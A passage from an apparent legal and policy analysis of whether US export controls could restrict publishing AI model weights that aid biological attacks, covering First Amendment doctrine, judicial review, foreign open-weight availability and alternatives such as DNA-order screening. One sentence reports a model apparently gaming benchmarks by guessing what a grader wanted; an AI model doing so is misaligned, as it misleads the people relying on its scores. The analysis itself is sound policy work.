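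In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that a social media company's choices about what to include in a feed can be expressive. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, argues that an AI developer's choices of training data, objectives and guardrails are similar. Paradis (2024) also starts from *Moody* and concludes that laws aimed at language models raise "significant, even urgent" First Amendment questions. A developer's choices may well be expressive, but most of them have little to do with why BIS would control a model. The developer might have to remove the model's ability to design a virus but could keep its tone, politics and manners.

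President Clinton's 1996 order on encryption software, reproduced in the U.S. Code, directed Commerce not to treat such software as "technology", the EAR's word for information. BIS, however, classified model weights as technology in 2025, under ECCN 4E091. Having treated weights as information, BIS would find it awkward to argue in court that they are only instructions to a machine. It could list biological models as software instead, but the deemed-export rule might then no longer cover them.

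Encryption code also scrambles a message without anyone having to understand it, whereas Model C could help make a pathogen only by producing advice that a person follows. The government would therefore be restricting the weights because of the advice the model might produce, which is close to restricting speech. A court could more easily treat Model A like the gun files.

A court would probably not treat a file of model weights as speech in itself, but it might give some protection to publishing a language model's weights because of the rights of the people who use the model. The paper that describes a model is clearly speech, and the source code used to train it very likely is too. Any rule for Model A should not restrict the paper or the code.

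### Is a publication license a prior restraint?

If weights are speech, this premise is much easier to defend, because a developer that must get permission before publishing or face prison is under the kind of control the First Amendment most clearly disfavors. A law that punishes harmful publication afterward at least lets people speak first.

The government's best reply is that export controls are general licensing laws. A city that requires a permit for every building isn't licensing the press when a newspaper applies for one. In *Bernstein*, the Ninth Circuit asked whether a license requirement was closely enough connected to expression to create a risk of censorship. A requirement that covers every overseas transfer of weights might not be. But the requirement that matters for Model C would depend on an exception to the published-information rule, so it would require a license to publish.

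BIS could also reply that it restricts only what reaches foreigners. Defense Distributed's practice lends this some support, since it screens visitors to its website and refuses to send files abroad or to unlicensed people in New Jersey. A developer might screen downloads in a similar way, but it would no longer be publishing the weights to everyone, and one American recipient could repost them. For an ordinary open release, a rule against posting also restrains speech to Americans.

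Mark and Scher distinguish two kinds of prior restraint. They class orders that suppress particular information, such as a decision to classify research, as "classic" prior restraints, which are presumptively unconstitutional. They treat a licensing system for releasing models as an "administrative" prior restraint, which they expect courts to permit if it has proper procedures. This distinction helps BIS much more if it writes a general rule with clear criteria than if it orders one company not to publish one file.

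### The tests a restraint must pass

| Test | When courts use it | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Classic prior restraint | The government blocks publication because of what it would communicate | A direct, immediate and irreparable threat |
| Strict scrutiny | A rule depends on the content of speech | A compelling interest, and no less restrictive way to serve it |
| Intermediate scrutiny | A rule has another target, such as what code does, but also burdens speech | An important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and a burden no greater than the interest requires |

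The *Progressive* case is the government's best example of a restraint that passed the strictest of these tests. In 1979 the magazine planned to publish an article by Howard Morland, who had worked out the basic principle of the hydrogen bomb largely from interviews and public sources. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts certain nuclear information regardless of who produced it. The judge accepted that the article did not give instructions for building a bomb, but he temporarily banned its publication because he thought it could help a medium-sized country build one sooner.

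This is close to saying that the article would give uplift to a capable team, but the decision is weak precedent for stopping the release of a model. It was a preliminary ruling by one trial judge, and no appeals court reviewed it because the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. The judge could also examine what each disputed passage of the article revealed, which nobody can do with Model C's weights. Above all, the government had to persuade a judge to block publication, whereas BIS can impose a license requirement with a letter.

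A general rule about code would more likely receive intermediate scrutiny. The Sixth and Second Circuits both chose that standard because code has a function as well as a message. In *Corley*, the Second Circuit then upheld a ban on posting a program whose main danger was that people would use it to copy films. Preventing a pandemic is a more important interest than preventing that copying. The Supreme Court has also deferred to the political branches on national security, as it did in 2025 when it upheld the law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or stop operating it in the United States. But Congress had passed that law after a long investigation, whereas BIS would have to rely on its own evidence.

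A narrow rule like the draft entry 1E3XX, which covers only models that BIS has tested and named, would probably survive intermediate scrutiny for a model that clearly met its standard. It would not restrict papers, code or most biological models, and it would let developers share weights privately with many foreign laboratories. A rule that covered every model above some size would be harder to defend, because it would restrict much harmless publication.

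The case would be closer under strict scrutiny. Preventing a pandemic is a compelling interest, but the developer of Model C could point to less restrictive options, such as removing the dangerous ability before release. It could also ask why the government was suppressing Model C if people could download Model D and it was just as good at the listed tasks. BIS would need comparative tests to answer this, but existing tests of uplift are imprecise. The draft entry's requirement to compare each model with published ones would therefore strengthen BIS's constitutional case.

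The 60-day hold in the draft entry is more vulnerable because it would also delay harmless models. BIS could argue that a short, fixed delay is the only way to test a model before it is irreversibly released. That is a good argument for holding models that show some warning sign, but not for holding every model. BIS could reduce the burden by clearing obviously harmless models within a few days.

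Several writers think that free-speech objections to AI safety laws are overstated. In 2024, Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* considered the objection that a California safety bill burdened the distribution of weights, and called it part of a "quite weak" line of criticism. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) took the opposite view, telling the Commerce Department that the First Amendment limits its ability to restrict the publication and use of open models. Both can be right, because a safety requirement that makes release more expensive burdens speech much less than a license requirement that can forbid it.

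### Safeguards for licensing systems

Courts can also strike down a licensing system because of its procedures, even if the government has a good reason for it. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that approved films, the Supreme Court held that the censor must decide quickly, that a court must be able to review the decision promptly, and that the censor must go to court and prove its case if it wants to forbid the film. Later decisions relaxed the last requirement for some ordinary business licenses. Other cases require clear standards, so that officials can't refuse permission because they dislike the speaker.

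In its withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion, the Ninth Circuit found that the EAR failed this test because officials had almost unlimited discretion, the process had no firm final deadline, and applicants couldn't ask a court to review a refusal. The basic system has not changed much since. BIS's rules call for a decision within 90 days, but BIS can pause that period in some circumstances or refer the application to the President.

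| Safeguard | Narrow biological rule | Secret notice to one company |
|---|---|---|
| Clear standards | Two listed abilities, though "substantially" is imprecise | An "unacceptable risk", with no published explanation of what makes it unacceptable |
| Quick decision | 60 days for testing; BIS could also set a firm deadline for licenses | No expiry date, and the ordinary license process |
| Prompt review by a court | Limited, because of ECRA | Equally limited, and outsiders may not know about the notice |
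| Government must prove its case in court | No | No |

BIS could improve the first two items itself, for example by treating an application as approved if it had not decided within 30 days and by publishing the test results that led it to name a model. But it can't restore the courts' power to review its decisions under the usual administrative law, because Congress removed that power. If weights are speech, even a carefully written rule would therefore have a procedural weakness that only Congress could fully fix.

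A secret notice would be much harder to defend. A company that received one might not know what evidence BIS had or what change would satisfy the agency. BIS would also be singling out one speaker, so a judge would want to know why the government had left similar models alone. If BIS acted to punish a developer for criticizing the government, the notice would violate the First Amendment even if weights aren't speech, because the criticism is. The August ruling against the Pentagon shows that this is a real possibility.

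Developers could also raise a separate constitutional objection, that a rule is too vague. New Jersey's law covered files that "may be used" to make a printer produce a gun, and Defense Distributed complained that nobody could tell what this meant. The Third Circuit disagreed, because whether a file can be used this way is a question of fact, even if it is sometimes hard to answer. Whether a model makes a task "substantially easier" is partly a matter of judgment, so a rule that made developers decide for themselves would be more open to this objection. If BIS named each model, its developer would know that the rule applied, but anyone who had altered a named model would still be unsure whether the rule covered the altered version.

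### The limit on controlling informational materials

As codified, section 4813(b) of ECRA bars BIS from using the act to control exports of items that "may not be regulated or prohibited under section 203(b)" of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the main sanctions statute. The third paragraph of section 203(b) (50 U.S.C. 1702(b)), known as the Berman Amendment, protects the export of "any information or informational materials", "regardless of format or medium of transmission". Its examples include publications, films, photographs, compact disks and news feeds.

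The Harvard Law Review article overlooks section 4813(b) when it calls the Berman Amendment "a limit the EAR lacks". Even if the EAR don't repeat the amendment, BIS issues them under ECRA and can't use them to exceed the powers Congress gave it. The same article notes that Legion's complaint about the June notice raised an informational-materials argument, but no court ruled on it.

The protection does not cover exports "otherwise controlled for export" under section 5 of the Export Administration Act of 1979, which concerned national security. It also excludes exports controlled under section 6, which concerned foreign policy, "to the extent that such controls promote the nonproliferation or antiterrorism policies" of the United States. Nor does it cover acts that the espionage laws prohibit.

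There is a good argument that weights are informational materials. They are information in the ordinary sense, the protection applies regardless of format, and BIS has classified them as technology. Treasury, which administers most sanctions, has generally applied the protection to materials that already exist when a transaction takes place. Weights ready for download meet that condition, but an answer a chatbot writes for one customer may not. In 2020 a federal judge also relied on this protection when he blocked Commerce from banning new downloads of TikTok, although that case concerned a video-sharing app.

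The counterargument is that the statute's examples are things people read, watch or listen to, unlike a file whose main purpose is to run a machine. Treasury's definition in *OFAC 31 CFR 536.306*, part of its drug-trafficking sanctions rules, expressly mentions software among the items that can lose the protection because of export controls. That wording also suggests that some software can be informational material, since there would otherwise be little need to exclude it. On balance, weights are more likely to qualify as informational materials than as speech.

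The outcome then depends on the exception, whose wording is out of date. *OFAC IEEPA ECRA* notes that ECRA repealed most of the 1979 act and discusses how the repeal may affect the protection. A developer could argue that nothing is now "controlled" under section 5 or 6, so the exception no longer applies and Congress has protected all information.

That reading would stop BIS from controlling even an unpublished method for growing smallpox, since the method is information too. Congress can't plausibly have intended this, because the same statute that contains section 4813(b) requires the government to control technology and defines technology as information. Courts also often read a reference to a particular section of another law as adopting that section as it stood at the time, so a later repeal doesn't affect the reference. The better reading is that the exception still covers the kinds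 of control that the old sections authorized, including controls on biological weapons technology.

A control on a dangerous biological model would promote nonproliferation, so it should fall within the exception even if weights are informational materials. BIS would have a stronger case if it listed the model and explained the biological risk than if it sent a notice about weights that were otherwise uncontrolled. A developer could argue that "otherwise controlled" requires a control separate from the challenged order. The government could reply, probably correctly, that "otherwise" only means under some law other than IEEPA.

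The limit would matter more if BIS stopped Model C's release mainly for an economic reason, such as keeping a foreign competitor from catching up, and mentioned biology only in passing. The nonproliferation exception would then fit poorly, although the government might still invoke national security.

Section 4813(b) limits controls on exporting and transferring items but doesn't mention the activities of US persons. BIS might therefore argue that the limit doesn't apply to a notice that treats publication as "support" for a weapons program. A court might reject that argument because the notice would impose the same ban under a different label.

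### Which claims a court can hear

A developer with a good legal argument may still be unable to get a court to consider it. People usually challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets courts cancel decisions that are unlawful, unexplained or arbitrary. But ECRA (50 U.S.C. § 4821) exempts the functions BIS exercises under it from most of the APA, including the rules on public comment and judicial review. The exceptions mainly preserve hearings for people facing civil penalties. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that studies government procedure, said the same exemption in the 1979 act made licensing decisions "final and unreviewable".

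The Ninth Circuit applied this exemption to the gun-file exception, which is the most likely model for a biological one, in *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2021). Twenty-two states and the District of Columbia had sued over the transfer of authority over gun files from the State Department to Commerce. A trial judge agreed that BIS had added the exception for posted files without giving the public a fair chance to comment. The appeals court ordered the case dismissed, holding that section 4821 barred the APA claims against Commerce and that the government had not otherwise agreed to be sued.

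Under this ruling, researchers probably couldn't get a court in the Ninth Circuit to cancel a BIS rule narrowing the exclusion for published information just because BIS hadn't asked for their comments. The ruling doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but section 4821 is clear enough that many would probably agree. One of the three judges dissented, mainly over the separate statute that governs the State Department's decisions.

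The states had brought only APA claims, so the ruling doesn't settle what happens to other kinds. Three routes probably remain:

- A developer can sue the responsible officials to stop them from violating the Constitution. The Supreme Court requires Congress to speak very clearly before it will treat a statute as barring constitutional claims, and section 4821 doesn't mention them.
- A developer can argue that officials have gone beyond the powers in ECRA. This succeeds only in extreme cases, and in 2025 the Supreme Court compared such claims to a Hail Mary pass in football. The developer must generally show that the agency violated a specific prohibition in a statute.
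- A developer that publishes without a license can defend itself if the government prosecutes or fines it. It would be risking prison on the strength of its legal argument.

These limits change which objections are useful. Section 4813(b) is a specific statutory prohibition, so a claim that BIS controlled protected information fits the second route unusually well, though the nonproliferation exception may defeat it. By contrast, the best objections to a notice about an open release come from BIS's own regulations. An open release is hard to call "a specific export", and section 734.7 excludes published weights from the EAR. Courts normally review violations of regulations under the APA, so the developer may be unable to get a judge to hear these objections until the government tries to punish it.

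### Models A and C

The university that built Model A should have little trouble showing that its paper and training code are speech. To protect the weights too, it would need evidence that scientists use them to test each other's claims, like the evidence about source code that persuaded the judges in *Bernstein*. The model's academic purpose helps the university's case, but the model mainly proposes biological sequences, so it resembles a file for making a gun more than an essay. A court would most likely apply intermediate scrutiny, if any.

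BIS could then probably require a license for Model A's weights under a narrow rule, if tests of the model showed a serious ability to help make a pandemic virus. It would have a harder time defending a ban based only on the laboratory's use of data from human viruses. The informational-materials limit is unlikely to block the license requirement, because the requirement would be a genuine nonproliferation control. If BIS instead sent the university a secret notice with no evidence or deadline, the university would have a good procedural claim, provided the court accepted that the weights were speech.

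Model C's developer has a weaker academic argument but a stronger one about its users, because the model produces language on almost every subject. A license requirement would limit how people could use the whole model to stop a few of its possible answers. BIS could reply that the company may still offer Model C over the internet, as Model B's company does, so people could still use the model but not run or alter it themselves. This reply depends on BIS accepting that remote use is not an export, contrary to the position it took in June.

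A narrow rule covering Model C would have a reasonable chance in court if independent tests supported it. A notice sent only to the developer, weeks before the release, would be more likely to fail if a judge treated the weights as speech. But the developer might not get to publish on time even with the better argument. In the 2016 gun-file case, the Fifth Circuit left the license requirement in place during the lawsuit because releasing the files could permanently harm national security. It did not decide whether the files were speech. A judge asked to allow Model C's release during the case would face the same problem, since nobody could recall the weights if the government later won.

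## Whether a control would reduce the risk

A license requirement for model weights reduces the risk of a biological attack only if it keeps the weights from someone who would misuse them and can't get comparable help elsewhere. It must also do so for long enough to prevent the attack or give defenders time to prepare. In the formula for comparing errors, p × e × L > C, these conditions determine e, the share of the expected harm that a control would prevent.

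Suppose that the harm from releasing Model C would be spread evenly over two years, and that a foreign company publishes a comparable model after three months. A control can then prevent at most 3/24 of the harm, or 12.5 percent. If it keeps the weights from 80 percent of would-be attackers during those months:

e = 0.125 × 0.8 = 0.1

With the earlier figures of $100 billion for L and 1 percent for p, the control would be worth up to $100 million, compared with $500 million when e was one half. Even this is too high, because some attackers would wait three months. The figures are invented, but they show how much the control's value depends on when a substitute appears.

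### What people can already download

ECRA treats foreign availability as a reason for restraint. Section 4811(6) states that one country's controls work less well on widely available items, and that such controls should be limited to protecting specific US national security and foreign policy interests. Section 4813(a)(6) requires Commerce to have a process for assessing whether a foreign item is comparable in quality to the controlled one and available in large enough quantities to make the control ineffective.

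Neither provision forbids a control on Model C, since preventing a pandemic is a specific national security interest. A developer probably couldn't sue to enforce them, because ECRA exempts BIS from most judicial review. But their test is the right one for judging whether a control would reduce the risk. Anyone can copy open weights, so their quantity is not an issue and the answer depends on their quality.

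Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones by finding the first day a publicly available closed model reached the open model's score on a general index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and the best US one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

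A license requirement for a US model no better than Ergo would therefore restrict a model that is weaker, at least in general ability, than one anyone can download from China. A control on open releases would reduce the risk only if it covered a US model clearly better than Kimi K3.1 Pro at the dangerous tasks. Model C might be such a model if it matches the best closed models.

Other measurements put the gap at three months to almost a year. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, put the average lag at about three months in October 2025. By May 2026, Epoch AI had found that the average since January was four months, similar to the difference in ability between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found a longer lag. It concludes that this Chinese model, probably the most capable open model when it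 came out in June 2026, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December.

Estimates of how far open models lag depend on the benchmarks used. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of roughly four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train toward public benchmarks, deliberately or not, so the private results are probably a better guide to how much a model could help an attacker with an unusual problem.

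Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested hacking ability in more detail. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Moonshot's model has since matched, on three new simulated networks, one of the two models in the June notice to Anthropic. Moonshot published the weights on November 4, less than five months after the notice. Even if Commerce had never withdrawn the notice, a foreign hacker could by then have downloaded an open model with similar ability on these tests.

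### The gap in biology

There is much less evidence about biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 to be only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the US models it tested, but CAISI didn't check whether those answers were correct.

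Two other results suggest that the gap may be wider in biology than in coding. *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3*, by LatchBio, a company that runs biology benchmarks, reports that Kimi K3 has coding scores like those of GPT-5.6 or Mythos. On nearly all of LatchBio's short tasks in drug development and biological data analysis, however, it performed more like Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026. Kimi K3 also kept trying to work out what a grader wanted, even when there was no grader, which is a reason to distrust some of its public scores. In April 2026, SecureBio compared GPT-5.5, a closed model, with other models, including leading open-weight ones, and GPT-5.5 was the best or among the best on every test of biological knowledge.

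None of these tests measures uplift. A fair guess is that open models trail closed ones by several months in biology, perhaps a somewhat longer lag than in general ability. BIS would need to compare Models C and D directly before it could say that Model C offers an attacker something Model D doesn't.

Much of what a specialist would want from a biological design tool is already public. Anyone can download Evo 2, a genome model; RFdiffusion, a University of Washington program for designing proteins; and Boltz-2, an MIT model that predicts how molecules bind. Justifying a control on Model A would therefore require evidence that it does something these tools can't.

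Foreign availability is nonetheless a weaker objection here than for language models. US laboratories produced all three of those tools, so a US rule could have applied before their release, and nobody has published a comparable measurement of how far Chinese design tools trail American ones. But the rule would have to overcome the exclusion for fundamental research. Withholding the weights while publishing the paper may also no longer achieve much, since a general-purpose model can now rebuild many published tools from their papers and recover most of their performance.

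### What a few months are worth

A delay can prevent an attack if something changes in the meantime. The police may catch the attackers, their group may fall apart, or defenders may fix the weakness that the attackers would have used the model to exploit. A three-month delay is far too short to build a vaccine factory, but it may be long enough for companies that make DNA to update their screening software.

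AISI makes a similar point about hacking, noting that the gap between closed and open models gives defenders advance notice of which capabilities will soon be available without safeguards. Defenders have that notice whenever the best models stay closed, whether or not a license is required. They would lose it if Model C's developer released weights as capable as the best closed model.

A consistent policy would also keep attackers behind the frontier continually, rather than only delaying their access to one model. If every US frontier model stayed closed, an attacker in December would have roughly the abilities that the best models had in September, or in the previous spring if the gap in biology is longer. That lag could matter a great deal if each new generation adds something dangerous, but very little if the generation already available is dangerous enough.

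The best closed models are American, so the most dangerous model anyone might release could easily be American too. Foreign developers could also learn from it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and another House committee reported in November that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If that is right, an open US release would help Chinese developers catch up. The committees had an interest in stressing American leadership, but the mechanism is plausible because anyone with a model's weights can train it further or collect unlimited answers from it.

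The size of some models would slow an attacker a little. Moonshot describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as having about three trillion weights, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). At two bytes each, the weights take up about 6 terabytes, and running the model takes far more than a home computer. An attacker would have to buy expensive hardware or rent it from a company that might notice. This obstacle is temporary. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best earlier models within a year. The obstacle doesn't apply to Model A, which fits on a laptop.

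Chinese developers have shown some restraint. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Moonshot said that before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, it had reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Both companies were worried about hacking, not biology, and both still published. But their decisions suggest that the United States and China could agree to hold back models with certain biological abilities, which would remove most of the foreign-availability problem. A US control would be easier to defend as part of such an agreement than on its own.

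### Attackers inside the United States

Export controls are meant to keep things from foreigners, but an attacker could well be American. The Justice Department concluded that a US Army biodefense scientist sent the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people. Giving controlled weights to a US citizen in the United States is normally not an export, so the developer would not need a license from BIS unless it knew of a weapons purpose or BIS had sent it a notice about support for one.

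A license requirement for an open release would still protect against a domestic attacker, though only as a side effect. The developer would have to withhold the weights from everyone or check each recipient's nationality. If it checked, it could set up a channel for Americans only, as Defense Distributed has done for gun files. A domestic attacker could then get Model C lawfully by showing a passport. BIS could not close this channel with an ordinary export license requirement, and the protection would weaken as identity checks became more convenient.

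Weights could leak abroad through the same channel, and a leak would be hard to trace once many people had identical copies. A developer could put a different hidden mark in each copy, but a recipient might erase the mark by training the model a little further.

Police might not find a domestic attacker's laboratory either. The Counterfactual's *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* describes an illegal biological laboratory in a Las Vegas house, which police and the FBI raided in January 2026. The same person had run a laboratory in Reedley, California, where officials had earlier found thousands of vials that included possible pathogens. Officials had known of a possible Las Vegas connection since 2023 but found the laboratory there only after a separate tip. The case shows that someone can keep biological materials in an American suburb for years, and an export control would not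 affect that. It is not evidence that anyone used AI or was building a weapon.

### Can anyone enforce it?

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. Inspectors can check a machine's serial number and visit the site where it is supposed to be. An AI service has no serial number or site to check, its users can disguise their location, and an American can pass its answers to a foreigner. R Street was writing about the June notice to Anthropic, which concerned a hosted model.

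The argument works against a nationality rule for chatbot users. It is too sweeping as a claim about export controls in general, since BIS has controlled unpublished technology and software for decades. It applies only partly to the open release of weights, because a known US company has to decide to publish Model C, and BIS can punish that company. A violation would be easy to detect because the release is public by definition.

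Once a model is public, a control can still target only the websites that host its weights and the companies that rent out computers. CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 for testing from Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. BIS could press US sites to remove such a file, though copies would remain abroad. The House Homeland Security Committee's report finds that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy, and that much of this use is hard to track. Removing Model D from American servers would therefore disrupt many ordinary businesses but barely slow an attacker.

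### Costs to safety testing

Existing export controls hinder the tests that would show whether a model is dangerous. When testers get a model to describe how to make a pathogen, their prompts, the model's answers and the report may all contain controlled information. Showing them to a foreign colleague can then be a deemed export. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that many leading biosecurity experts are Canadian, British or from the European Union.

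Getting permission to include foreign experts in a test can take a month or more, while developers often want the tests finished in weeks. A company can delay its release, exclude the foreign experts and accept a worse test, or break the law. Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that rules meant to prevent biological weapons may be making them more likely.

Their evidence is mainly legal analysis and OpenAI's complaint to the White House, not a count of tests that companies canceled, so the size of the problem is uncertain. The Commerce rules are also less strict than the State Department's. Most of the experts in question come from Australia Group countries, which Commerce exempts for certain biological technology. The State Department's arms regulations, which apply to information about agents designed or modified for military use, have exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia, but these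 don't cover controlled information about biological agents. Both agencies can grant permission for several years at a time, so a company that plans ahead can avoid some of the delay.

Bloomfield and colleagues want both agencies to publish guidance with guaranteed response times for testers. They also propose a new license exception at Commerce and a matching exemption at State, so that approved organizations could test models with foreign specialists without waiting for permission each time. The conditions might include:

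- only foreign experts from listed low-risk countries
- staff screening and a biosecurity plan at each organization
- records that the government can review, with periodic audits

BIS had not answered with an advisory opinion by August 2026.

Bloomfield and colleagues also see a benefit in the existing rules. If a model's answers can be illegal exports, a company has a reason to test the model before release to find out what it will reveal. That incentive works only if testing is legally safer than not testing.

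A new entry for weights would add to the problem, because if BIS listed Model B's weights, foreign testers might need licenses for the model itself as well as for the results. Testers who only query the model over the internet should be unaffected, unless BIS again treats remote use as an export, as it did in June. The exception that Bloomfield and colleagues propose should cover weights too, and BIS should publish it at the same time as any new entry.

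### Costs to science and defense

Open weights let outside researchers examine how a model works internally and test ways to make its safeguards harder to remove, which they can't do with a closed model. A control would also apply to people who defend against biological threats. Bloomfield and colleagues cite a paper in *Science* that exposed ways AI could defeat the screening of DNA orders and helped fix the weakness. Its contributors worked at institutions in the United States, Switzerland and Britain. If a license requirement had kept some of them from getting the tools they needed, the weakness might have lasted longer.

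These costs (C in the formula) depend heavily on how many models BIS controls. A rule that named one or two models and let vaccine laboratories in allied countries use them would have a small C, and may be worth having even if e is only 0.1. A rule for every model trained on human viruses would need a much larger e, because it would burden hundreds of harmless projects and some researchers would stop publishing instead of paying a lawyer.

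A control could also shift market share from Model C to Model D, because a company that can't get one may adopt the other. The House committees warn that the United States lacks an open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers want. The switch would make little difference to biological risk, because an attacker can remove either model's safeguards, but it would make American businesses more dependent on models that the US government can't influence.

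### Monitoring instead of restriction

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another part of the Commerce Department, considered most of these arguments in 2024. That July it recommended monitoring open-weight models for now instead of restricting them. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* compares three policies: restricting weights, building the capacity to monitor them and respond, and accepting or promoting openness. It says that limits on models trained on biological data could make weapons harder to design. But restrictions could slow safety research and push investment abroad, and the risks would persist if other capable countries didn't adopt similar limits.

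That condition now holds. Chinese companies publish models close to the frontier, so the case against a broad US control is stronger than it was in 2024. The case for a narrow control is also stronger, because models have become much better at biology.

US policy since then has mixed NTIA's second and third options. BIS left published weights out of its January 2025 entry for model weights, and CAISI now tests prominent open models. In September 2026 Congress advanced a bill to promote US open-source models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The House committees recommended in November that the country "Build the American Alternative".

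Monitoring is only useful if someone can act on the result. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 quickly, on July 8, 22 days after the weights became public. The government learned from it what attackers could now obtain, but the assessment could not have stopped the release. For Model C, the assessment would come before the release because of the notice period in the draft entry 1E3XX.

### Screening, data limits and managed access

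A would-be attacker needs more than a model. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, finds that the gap between what AI can do on a computer and what people can do in a laboratory is still a significant constraint. Measures that apply at the laboratory stage work no matter whose model the attacker used.

| Measure | Effect if the attacker uses Model D | Effect on a US citizen | Main way around it |
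|---|---|---|---|
| License for open release | None | Blocks access only if the developer withholds the weights from Americans too | Use a foreign model, or find a leaked copy |
| Screening of DNA orders | Same as for any other model | Same as for a foreigner | Use a company that doesn't screen, or make the DNA |
| Limits on pathogen training data | Little, unless the data is still private | Same as for a foreigner | Train the model further on public data |
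| Managed access to a design tool | None | Lets the provider check and monitor users | Use a public tool, or rebuild the restricted one |

In gene-synthesis screening, a company that makes DNA to order compares each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and checks who the customer is. This can stop an attacker whether they got a virus design from Model A or a protocol from Model D. It doesn't help if the attacker grows a natural pathogen or extracts ricin from castor beans. It can also miss a sequence that a design tool has altered, which is the weakness the researchers in *Science* found. A customer can also look for a supplier that doesn't screen.

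Even so, universal screening would probably reduce the risk more than an export control on weights, because it would still work after a comparable foreign model appeared. A control on weights would help where screening fails, for example against a model that taught people to culture a pathogen they already had. If tests showed that Model C could disguise dangerous sequences, a three-month delay would also give DNA companies time to update their screening software before the weights were public.

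Limits on training data can make Model A safer without restricting who uses it, but others can add public data that the developer left out, as happened with Evo. Restricting new data is more promising. NTI expects data to remain a critical bottleneck and to widen the gap between open and proprietary tools. If a laboratory measured which mutations made hundreds of virus variants spread more easily, withholding the results would hold back design tools everywhere, including in China. It would also hold back vaccine research, so the laboratory might share the results only with approved scientists.

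Managed access means keeping the tool on a server and controlling who uses it, or giving the weights only to people who apply. In 2024 Google DeepMind published the code for AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules, but gave the weights only to approved academic researchers. NTI reports that more companies now offer biological design through websites, where customers can use a model without seeing its weights or data. It warns that limited access can make it harder for outsiders to learn what these models can do.

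An export rule could encourage this arrangement. If BIS required a license to publish Model A's weights but said clearly that foreign scientists could use the model on the university's server without one, the laboratory would have a practical alternative to open release. Someone would have to pay for the server and for staff to review requests, and a laboratory with a modest budget may not have the money.

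## Legal powers outside the Commerce Control List

A Commerce license requirement can't reach copies of Model D abroad, and it protects against an American attacker only as a side effect. The government has other powers over dangerous technology, but Congress and the agencies designed them for weapons, sanctions and foreign equipment. In 2026, members of Congress proposed bills that would let officials block a model's release directly.

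### The State Department's arms regulations

The State Department controls weapons through the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which it issues under the Arms Export Control Act. As Bloomfield and colleagues explain, the ITAR cover biological agents specifically designed or modified for military purposes. The regulations also cover "technical data", the ITAR's equivalent of technology in the EAR. Commerce controls an ordinary culture of anthrax bacteria, but a method for weaponizing the spores may fall under the ITAR.

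The ITAR would be a stronger tool than the EAR against an open release, because State treats posting technical data where foreigners can access it as an export. The ITAR exclude information in the public domain, but in the litigation over gun files, State maintained that uploading controlled data without permission does not put it in the public domain. If Model C's weights were technical data, its developer would therefore need a license to post them, regardless of Commerce's rule on published information.

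The weights probably aren't technical data, however. The term covers information required to design, develop, produce or operate a listed weapon, so this argument has the same weakness as the argument that ECCN 1E001 already covers weights. It is even weaker here because the agent must also be militarized. A model trained on secret military data about making anthrax spores more lethal might qualify, but Model A, a general tool for designing biological sequences, would not. The university could also rely on the ITAR's exclusion for fundamental research. The ITAR are more likely to apply to a particular answer, for example if Model B gives a foreign user an unpublished method for weaponizing a pathogen.

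The State Department could add weights to its list of weapons, as it once did with encryption software. Its regulations reserve the list for items that perform like a listed weapon or give a critical military or intelligence advantage. A general-purpose chatbot doesn't obviously do either. If the department applied that standard loosely, developers would have trouble challenging it, because the Arms Export Control Act bars courts from reviewing a decision to list an item.

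Listing would also be burdensome. The State Department requires permission for virtually every transfer of technical data to a foreign person, so Model B's company would need approval for each foreign engineer who handles the weights, including Canadians and Britons. But one American could give the weights to another without a license.

### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the President block or regulate transactions involving property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The President must first declare an emergency over an unusual threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The power is broad enough that presidents used it to keep the EAR in force from 2001, when the previous export statute lapsed, until Congress passed ECRA in 2018.

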